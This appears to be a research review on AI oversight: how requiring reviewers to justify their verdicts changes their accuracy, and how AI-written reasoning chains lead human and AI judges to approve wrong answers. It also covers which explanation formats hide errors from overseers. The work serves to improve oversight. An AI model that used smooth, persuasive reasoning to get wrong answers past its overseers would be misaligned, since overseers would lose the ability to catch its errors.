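Trained coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for *integrative complexity*, which measures how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well they connect them. Someone who wrote only that killing is always wrong would score 1, while someone who weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person would score 3. To score 5, a person had to give some explanation of how the considerations fit together.

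| Person to whom participants expected to justify their opinions | Complexity of thoughts written before the opinion | Complexity of thoughts written after the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to justify their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know made people's thinking more complex if they wrote down their thoughts first, and less complex if they gave their opinion first. Giving an opinion first made no clear difference to people who didn't have to justify it, so the drop in complexity seems to come from having to defend a position. A review form that puts the verdict above the box for reasons could therefore produce one-sided reasons, even if reviewers know from the start that they will have to write them.

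People who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions still conformed to their audience. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, their average opinion was 4.80 if they didn't have to justify their views, 5.49 if they expected to meet a liberal, and 4.37 if they expected to meet a conservative. People who gave their opinions first hardly shifted. The time to think apparently helped the first group talk themselves into the audience's view, whereas Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to adopt it without much thought. The balance of liberal and conservative thoughts they wrote down, which they had been told were confidential, accounted for part of the shift.

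The experiment measured how people reasoned, not whether they were right, and the largest gain was only half a point. More complex thinking can also make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which accountability made people pay more attention to evidence against their views and improved the calibration of their confidence. But they cite other research in which it made people more easily distracted by barely relevant details and more attached to failing projects. A reviewer who expects to defend a verdict might find a real flaw in an AI's answer, or might give weight to a trivial one to look thorough.

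Professionals conform too. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would accept, instead of the most accurate information. Reviewers are in a similar position if they work for the company that built an AI system and know that the company wants to release it soon.

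### Answering for the method or for the result

An organisation can hold reviewers accountable for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or for whether it was right (*outcome accountability*). For example, it could assess reviewers of AI-written code by whether they traced each function and ran the tests, or by how many bugs they missed.

Laboratory research mostly favours process accountability over outcome accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who compared the two in 1996, likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance. But in their experiments, process accountability did not make judgments more accurate overall, according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017). It improved calibration in one experiment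 and discrimination in the other, and it also led people to use irrelevant information more often.

The benefit of having to justify a decision may depend on the task. In an *elemental* task, each feature counts for a fixed amount, so a person can add up the evidence. In a *configural* task, the importance of one feature depends on the others, as when a joke improves a reply to a friend but ruins a condolence letter. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people who had to justify how they made their judgments did better than people accountable for outcomes on elemental tasks, but not on configural tasks.

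These comparisons don't show whether process accountability is better than no accountability at all. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by having people estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. In the elemental version, with 110 participants, the right answer was a simple sum:

toxicity = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

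where each x is the size or number of one feature, from 0 to 5. The configural version, with 144 participants, multiplied some of the features together. Everyone made 250 practice judgments and learned the right answer after each. In 20 of them, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

Justifying made no clear difference to accuracy in either task. On new bugs, the typical error in the configural task was 6.2 points for people who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for those who hadn't. In the elemental task it was 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical analysis favoured no effect in both cases. The researchers had also expected justification to make people rely on rules instead of comparing each bug with ones they remembered, which would have hurt them in the configural task, but it didn't. These results are some evidence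 that asking for reasons doesn't always disrupt tacit judgment. However, participants wrote their reasons only after each estimate was final, and both groups were paid for accuracy.

Participants were slightly less confident immediately after writing a justification, as people also are after trying to explain how a zipper works. The quality of a person's justifications was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with correlations of −0.03 in the configural task and 0.16 in the elemental one, so a manager who used the written reasons to pick the best judges would have done little better than chance.

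### A forecasting contest in which process accountability did worse

The longest test, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), ran for ten months in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence research. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three kinds of accountability. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test, and could update their estimates and explain them in writing. All had the same training in good forecasting practice.

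One group of forecasters was accountable only for accuracy. A second was accountable only for process. Half of its score came from other forecasters' ratings of its written reasons, and half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources. A third group was equally accountable for accuracy and process.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated Brier scores, where lower is better. Always predicting 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 on the scale they used, rather than the more familiar 0.25. The group accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. People judged on their reasoning therefore made worse forecasts than people judged only on accuracy. A fourth group, with no accountability, did worst at 0.411, but its members also received no training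 or feedback, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

The groups accountable for accuracy also saw their accuracy scores as each question closed, whereas the process group learned the outcomes but saw its scores only at the end. Some of the difference may be due to that feedback. The process group's written reasons were more useful to other forecasters, however, and an organisation might accept slightly worse verdicts from a reviewer whose notes help colleagues.

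Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, offer a reason why laboratory results may not carry over to workplaces. In most experiments, people accountable for their process don't know what the evaluator considers a good process, so they try to reason in a way that anyone would accept. Employees usually do know, because they have a manual or checklist, and they can satisfy the evaluator by following it even if it is a bad one. The paper also cites a 2006 study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which pressure to justify procedures made people more prone to the decoy effect, where adding a clearly inferior third option makes one of the original two look better. People can easily defend choosing that option by pointing out that it is better than the decoy.

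Outcome accountability has its own problems. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paid for services. Reviewers assessed on accuracy could similarly pass difficult cases to someone else. Unlike forecasts, most AI outputs also have no set date on which the right verdict becomes known. To hold reviewers accountable for results, an organisation would have to slip outputs with known faults into their work, or pay experts to check a sample.

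### Reasons for and reasons against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether the kind of reason people give affects their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Participants answered two-choice general-knowledge questions. In the first experiment, some listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing one and estimating the probability that it was right. This made them much better calibrated. In the second experiment, participants chose an answer first and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only writing a reason against the chosen answer improved calibration.

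This is probably because people who have chosen an answer have already thought of reasons for it, so they learn nothing new by writing one down. Review forms usually ask "Why did you choose this verdict?", which calls for that same kind of reason. The AI model that Yoon and colleagues studied likewise became overconfident when its reasoning left out the alternatives.

Stephen Hoch found a similar pattern in 1985 when business students predicted how their job searches would go. Thinking of reasons why something might not happen made their predictions more accurate, while thinking of supporting reasons did not. Both studies involved people who tended to be overconfident, which limits how far the advice applies. A reason against the verdict that lowers a reviewer's confidence from 90% to 80% improves calibration if the reviewer is right 75% of the time, but worsens it if the reviewer is right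 95% of the time. Neither study involved AI output, and better calibration doesn't mean that people corrected their wrong answers.

### Labelling data and taking advice from an AI

Evidence from data labelling is closer to oversight. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to rate how relevant web pages were to a search. Some workers also had to copy a short passage from the page to support each rating. Over about 10,000 ratings, those who supplied passages gave more reliable ratings, and experienced workers took no longer when they had to supply one.

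This kind of reason differs from most of those in the accountability experiments because copying a passage sends the worker back to the evidence on the page and doesn't require them to put an impression into their own words. Workers also had to copy a passage for every rating, so no rating took less work than another. The same request would suit a reviewer checking whether an AI's summary matches its source, but it would be less useful for judging tone, which may not depend on any one passage.

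People can also be made to think without writing anything. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ways to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

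Nobody in the experiment had to justify a choice, so it doesn't test the value of written reasons. It does show that changing when reviewers see the AI's answer can lead them to think for themselves, which is part of what organisations hope to gain by requiring justifications.

### When rejecting the AI's answer takes more work

Many review tools let a person approve an AI's output with one click but require more work to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to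 type the correct one.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones. Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer of the wrong figures, which lowered their recall, and fewer of the right ones, which lowered their false-positive rate. Overall they were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%. The paper's abstract mentions only that they accepted more wrong figures.

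Both results are possible because of how accuracy adds up over the seven tables:

change in accuracy = (3 × fall in false-positive rate − 4 × fall in recall) ÷ 7

For example, if recall fell by 3 percentage points, the false-positive rate would have to fall by almost 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2.

Beck and colleagues think that workers accepted doubtful figures to save effort, much as people answering surveys say "no" once they learn that a "yes" leads to further questions. This would make workers less willing to reject a figure without making them better at telling correct figures from wrong ones. But having to type the right figure could also have helped some workers, because a person who suspects an error and then can't find a better number in the table may realise that the AI was right.

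The accuracy advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task. This is only weak evidence that the advantage was due to chance. If typing corrections made people more accurate by making them spend longer on each table, adjusting for time would hide a real benefit.

Extra work also can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Workers caught 82% of errors where the figure was misspelled or made up, and about 77% where it came from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

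If an organisation needs both a verdict and a correction, Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that the first reviewer gains nothing by accepting a doubtful output.

### Written reasons for overruling an algorithm

Writing a justification takes more effort than typing a number, so requiring reviewers to justify rejections might have a larger effect. New Jersey's bail law, for example, already requires judges to explain in writing why they depart from a risk assessment's recommendation. But the state introduced the assessment and the requirement in the same reform, so a change in judges' decisions wouldn't show the effect of the requirement alone.

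A simple calculation shows how the burden could matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that the algorithm's recommendation is wrong. Let v be the value the official places on making the right decision, and k the cost of writing the reasons, both measured in minutes of the official's time. Overruling the algorithm is worth the trouble only if

p · v − k > (1 − p) · v, which means p > ½ + k/(2v)

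An official who doesn't have to write reasons for overruling the algorithm will overrule it whenever it is more likely wrong than right. Suppose overruling requires written reasons that take 12 minutes, and a right decision is worth an hour of the official's time. The official will then overrule the algorithm only when it is more than 60% likely to be wrong, so recommendations that are between 50% and 60% likely to be wrong will go through. An official who is busier, or who cares less about each case, will accept recommendations that are even more likely to be wrong.

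The audience adds to this pressure. An official who overrules an algorithm usually has to justify it to the organisation that chose the algorithm, and may guess that the organisation would prefer agreement. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people moved towards their audience's views when they knew what those views were. The wording of the request could matter too. Patil and colleagues note that "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sends a friendlier signal than a demand to defend one's views, though they say researchers have yet to study these signals fully.

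If reviewers also had to give reasons for approvals, both choices would require the same extra effort, k. But reviewers might paste the same sentence under every approval. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, would take less work, but in their experiment it didn't make people more accurate.

None of these experiments directly tested the effect of making people who check AI output justify their verdicts in writing. Beck and colleagues varied whether people had to supply a correction, so their study doesn't show whether loan officers, for example, would reject fewer AI recommendations if they had to justify each rejection in writing. Researchers could test this by assigning reviewers to justify only rejections, every verdict, or no verdicts, then comparing recall and false-positive rates on outputs with known faults.

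## How explanations written by an AI sway the overseer who reads them

When an AI system explains its answer, the explanation can contain both evidence that the overseer can check and wording that only makes the answer sound right. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958. The model wrote in its reasoning that the first Toyota sold there was a 1958 Toyopet, and that some sources give 1957 for the first import. A reader could look up both claims, and the second leads to the correct date, 1957. But the model also called 1958 "the commonly accepted answer", which reassures readers without giving them evidence.

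A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before × P(explanation | right) ÷ P(explanation | wrong)

Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and it writes a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should raise the overseer's confidence in an answer from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose the overseer checks the facts in each explanation, and they hold up for 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. Passing this check should raise the overseer's confidence from 50% to 75%. An overseer who treats a convincing explanation as if it had passed the check will approve too many wrong answers.

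### AI judges that see the reasoning behind an answer

Tu and colleagues had ten AI judges say whether they were certain that an answer was correct. The answers came from the small model Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% of 500 short factual questions right. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning Qwen3-8B had written before it, and they replied without writing any reasoning themselves. Each pair in the table gives the result without Qwen3-8B's reasoning, then with it. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

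| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

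When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning, its approval rate rose from 57.8% to 88.0%, although fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. The size of this effect is uncertain, because approvals rose only from 53.7% to 61.7% in another of the team's experiments with the same judge and kind of question.

Claude agreed with the truth more often after seeing the reasoning, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges such as Claude can use the reasoning as evidence. However, the d′ values suggest that Claude only became stricter, which raises agreement when most answers are wrong. It rejected 51 of the 116 right answers after seeing the reasoning, compared with 11 before. If half the answers had been right, its agreement would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. The instructions may have contributed to the strictness, because judges had to reply "certain" or "uncertain" and the researchers counted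 "uncertain" as a rejection. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often includes hesitant phrases such as "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958", which give a judge good reason to be less certain even when the answer is right.

Claude did much worse when it read the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, whose answers were right about 46% of the time. Without the reasoning, Claude approved 12% of the wrong answers and judged 90.0% of all answers correctly. With it, Claude approved 63% of the wrong answers and its accuracy fell to 55.8%. Its d′ fell from 2.6 to 0.4, which means it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. A judge that resists one model's explanations may therefore still be swayed by those of a better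 writer.

### Why easy questions hide the problem

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B approved more wrong answers when it was shown the reasoning behind them. Of the 30 wrong answers among the 500, it approved 12 without the reasoning and 26 with it. Its agreement with the truth still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94.0% of the answers were right and, with the reasoning, it approved 99.0% of them all. A judge that approved every answer would have scored 94.0%.

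The same thing happened on MATH500, a set of harder problems. About 85% of the answers there were right, and Qwen3-8B's agreement rose only from 85.0% to 86.6% when it saw the reasoning. The researchers then made a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers, where seeing the reasoning lowered the model's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%. A test of whether explanations help an overseer therefore needs to include enough wrong answers.

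### Interrupting the reasoning

To find out what made the reasoning persuasive, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to it, such as one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These sentences broke the flow of the argument. In other versions, the researchers made one or all of them false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge approved. Every row covers the same answers, 44.8% of which were right.

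| Reasoning shown to the judge | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 74.8 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Original | 91.0 | 97.2 | 48.6 | 24.4 |
| True sentences added at the end | 86.0 | 95.4 | 39.2 | 1.8 |
| True sentences added at the start | 61.0 | 92.8 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| Same, with one sentence false | 58.8 | 95.0 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Same, with all four false | 47.6 | 95.2 | 23.4 | 0.0 |

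Interrupting the flow of the reasoning affected approvals much more than adding a falsehood did. Starting the reasoning with four true but irrelevant sentences lowered Qwen3-8B's approval rate by 30 points, and making one of those sentences false lowered it by only 2 more. Making all four false lowered the rate further for Qwen3-8B but raised it for GPT-4o. Llama approved about 95% of the answers even when the reasoning began with four false statements.

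The stronger judges detected a problem but didn't respond to it sensibly. The added sentences had no bearing on whether an answer was right, yet DeepSeek rejected nearly every answer that came with them, including almost all the right ones. A judge that rejects clumsy reasoning this readily will probably also accept smooth reasoning too easily.

### People judging answers they can't work out themselves

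Explanations also made people agree more with an AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct, in 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites later research suggesting that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer (Fok and Weld, 2024), and that people verify only when it takes little enough effort (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023). When checking is too much work, people have little to judge the answer by except how convincing the explanation sounds.

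Palod and colleagues tested this on 125 high-school graduates, using science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Different groups saw different explanations. The d′ values are calculated from the other two columns.

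| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the arguments for and against did, because people accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, so most of these differences could be chance. It is clearer that no explanation protected people well, since every group accepted about half of the wrong answers.

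People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated it as unhelpful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more also noticed fewer errors. An overseer who already leans towards the AI's answer may therefore be the least likely to find mistakes in its explanation.

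The format of an explanation affects how easily people can check it. Lim and colleagues gave 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted error. People found the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time in reasoning that set out a plan and then carried it out. Yet slightly more people named the plan format as their favourite than the step-by-step one. These percentages probably rest on fewer than 30 judgments each. Still, an organisation shouldn't choose a format by asking its reviewers which one they like.

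Rewording an AI's explanations can also help people judge its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Explanations reworded to reflect the model's confidence made people better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Links to sources help less reliably. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites some research in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and other research in which citations raised trust even when they barely supported the answer.

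### Arguments about things people already know

AI explanations can sway people even on questions of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and one against it. Its argument against the bedroom was that people in many households share one. The table shows average ratings for questions about social situations and for questions of general common sense.

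| Argument shown | Social: right answers | Social: wrong answers | General: right answers | General: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't usually argue for something obvious, so an argument that a bedroom is private may make readers wonder whether it is. The effect may be slightly exaggerated, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters. When 17 AI models rated the same answers, arguments in favour raised their ratings of both right and wrong answers, but raised those of wrong answers more.

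Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. On the social questions, the gap was 1.77 points with no argument and 0.97 with arguments on both sides. This seems to conflict with the exam experiment, in which arguments for and against helped. The results probably differ because the exam participants had little other information, while people answering common-sense questions could already judge well and the arguments made their judgment worse. Exam participants who said they knew the answer immediately also did best with no explanation. They judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw arguments on both sides, although these groups were tiny.

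### Chatbots and the feeling of understanding

Reading an explanation can also make overseers think they understand more than they do. In the experiment in *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before predicting, one group asked a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third read nothing. The chatbot group had the largest gap between predictions and later ratings, and its explanations were less accurate than those of the group that read the texts directly.

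Since both groups read the same words, something about asking a chatbot must have caused the difference. The students may have read its answers less carefully because they felt they could ask again, but the experiment didn't test this. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a related finding by Chromik and colleagues that people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

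### Does the overseer's own reasoning help?

The judges in Tu's experiments had to answer at once, so they might have resisted the explanations better if they had been able to reason first. The closest evidence is discouraging. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the key condition, one analyst disagreed with everyone else. The analyst described a sound method, but sometimes reported statistics that it could not have produced. In one case, data on 2,400 accounts supposedly gave an estimate of 75% with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The real interval would be far wider:

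0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.75 ± 0.017

That is roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed this claim by itself, it identified the flaw every time. In the conversation, though, impossible statistics swayed it about as much as valid ones. Across three subjects, the analyst's influence on Opus averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, on a scale where 0 means that the model followed the other sources and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure.

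Pradhan and Goley repeated the test on four models with thinking on and off, and the problem remained either way. Opus questioned the impossible confidence interval in 15% of its chains of thought, but still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those cases. In one such case, it called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous.

A checklist that named the relevant statistical checks worked better than Pradhan and Goley acknowledge. They describe the result as blanket scepticism because models also lost trust in valid statistics, but Opus's score fell further with impossible statistics (from 0.67 to 0.28) than with valid ones (from 0.68 to 0.50). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also became more selective, while two open models came to trust both kinds of statistics more. The writer of such a checklist must know in advance what kind of flaw to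 look for. The models were weighing several people's claims, so the results may not carry over to a judge reviewing one AI's explanation.

Reasoning probably protects an overseer better when the overseer works out a result of its own to compare with the explanation, as the judge that counted the sevens did. A model that only thinks about a persuasive argument may just repeat it.

Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied circular explanations, which restate what they are supposed to explain. One example was that crushing candy can produce light because the candy is crushed. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" made readers more satisfied with the explanation, though they found it no easier to understand. Even invented technical terms had this effect, apparently because readers assumed that the terms supplied what the explanation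 was missing. Trying to explain the subject themselves gives people some protection against this effect.

In one experiment, 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon, then wrote their own explanations and rated the originals again. Writing their own explanations roughly halved the advantage of jargon, from about 1.1 rating points to 0.5, mostly because people noticed gaps that the jargon had hidden. This exercise may not help against an explanation that is complete but wrong, such as the smooth reasoning that led Claude to approve most of DeepSeek's wrong answers.

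## When an overseer should explain, and in what order

People are less impressed by the jargon in someone else's explanation if they write their own before rereading it, so the order of steps in a review can affect the result. An organisation designing a review has to decide whether to ask reviewers for reasons, and whether they should write them before or after the verdict. The answer depends largely on how good the overseer's immediate judgment is. Asking for reasons can damage an impression that is accurate but hard to put into words, but this isn't a concern when the impression is inaccurate.

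### When an immediate judgment is worth protecting

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to the right answer, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions work well.

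Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Stock traders have no such cues, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and felt their tongues to confirm it. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

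Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable sign of a good intuition, and that skill at one task may not extend to another. For example, auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

The table applies the two conditions to oversight. Its entries are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Task | Regular cues? | Does the reviewer learn the right answer? |
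|---|---|---|
| Spotting code that will fail its tests | Yes | Within minutes |
| Predicting whether a reply will comfort a grieving user | Probably | Only if the user's reaction reaches the reviewer |
| Choosing the more accurate of two answers | Often | Rarely, unless someone checks the facts |
| Noticing that an AI agent has hidden a mistake | Unclear | Almost never when the reviewer misses it |
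| Predicting the long-term effects of releasing a model | Few | After years, if at all |

Even experienced reviewers may get one-sided feedback. If users never see rejected outputs, their complaints can reveal bad approvals but not bad rejections. The cues reviewers rely on may also change when a developer replaces the AI model, since the new one may make different mistakes. Reviewers don't need feedback to say which of two replies they would rather receive, because they are the authority on their own taste, but they do need it to predict what other users would prefer.

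An organisation can test immediate judgments by giving reviewers outputs with known answers and comparing their quick verdicts with their considered ones. It can also learn what good judges respond to without asking for reasons each time. The nurses couldn't say at first how they recognised infections, but researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature. These cues then went into a training programme for new nurses.

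### Four orders for the verdict and the reasons

**Verdict only.** Reviewers who give only a verdict can't replace their impression with whatever is easiest to write. This option also takes the least work, but nothing prompts reviewers to look for their own mistakes, and auditors get no written reasoning to check.

An experiment at Alibaba took this order to its limit with an AI judge that wrote nothing. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple formula to estimate users' satisfaction from a model's internal activity. On 700 real conversations, the formula's agreement with human experts was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they wrote their judgments, the same model scored 0.62 and a stronger model scored 0.73. But the formula had learned from the experts' ratings and the written judges had not, which could explain much of the gap.

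The results also depended on what was being judged. Another comparison used different data and the same underlying model for both methods. The formula agreed better with people about how wordy a conversation was (0.65 against 0.24), while a judge trained to write critiques agreed slightly better about coherence (0.52 against 0.47). Sun and colleagues think judging coherence requires step-by-step deduction, and suggest judges with a chain of thought may suit tasks such as debugging code.

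**Giving reasons before the verdict** lets the reasons correct the verdict, which is why this order works well for mathematics and code. But reasons that are easy to state can then influence the verdict too much, as seems to have happened with the posters. An AI judge may also become too sure of its verdict, which lowers recall when an organisation can tolerate few false alarms.

When reviewers give their verdict before their reasons, they record their first judgment before writing an explanation can change it. However, people who have committed to an opinion and expect to defend it tend to think about it more one-sidedly, so the reasons may be little more than a defence of the verdict. Reviewers who know they will have to explain may also choose a verdict that is easy to justify.

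If an AI judge has no hidden reasoning, an explanation written after the score can't affect the score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed more with people when it gave its score before its explanation. Because the researchers needed only the scores, this order also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. They mention the result in describing their methods and didn't test it in a controlled experiment. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found an advantage for the opposite order, with most judges more consistent when they explained first.

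**Score, reasons, second score.** If the organisation keeps both scores, it preserves the first impression and also learns what explaining did to it. Suppose reviewers use this order on 200 outputs with known answers:

| | Both scores right | Only the second right | Only the first right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pieces of code | 70 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 replies judged for tone | 74 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

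Explaining raised accuracy on code from 72% to 88% but lowered it on tone from 82% to 76%, so an organisation should use the second score for code and the first for tone. Overall accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, so an organisation that looked only at the total would use the second score for both.

The main risk is that the first score biases the second towards it. Kahneman and Klein describe how people give a much higher estimate of the average price of German cars when first asked whether it is above or below $100,000 than when asked the same question with $30,000. A reviewer's own first score might have a similar effect. AI judges show a related tendency. He and colleagues found that a model's early position usually predicts which way its reasoning will move. Debate between two copies of a model didn't solve this for decisions about research papers. The Martingale Score, which measures the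 tendency, was positive in all 18 tests with debate, compared with 15 of 18 with ordinary reasoning.

An AI judge can keep its first score from influencing its second by producing them in separate conversations. People can't forget their first score, so an organisation could ask a different reviewer for the reasoned one, though this takes a second person's time. In either case, the organisation should decide in advance which score counts for which task. Otherwise a manager could pick whichever score is more convenient.

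### Rating the parts before the whole

Rating separate traits first can slow down an overall judgment, as writing out reasons can. In 1956, Kahneman found that interviewers in the Israeli army were poor at predicting how well recruits would do. He had them rate six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and the average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the interviewers' overall impressions had. An intuitive rating made after the other six was also useful, and combining it with them gave the best predictions.

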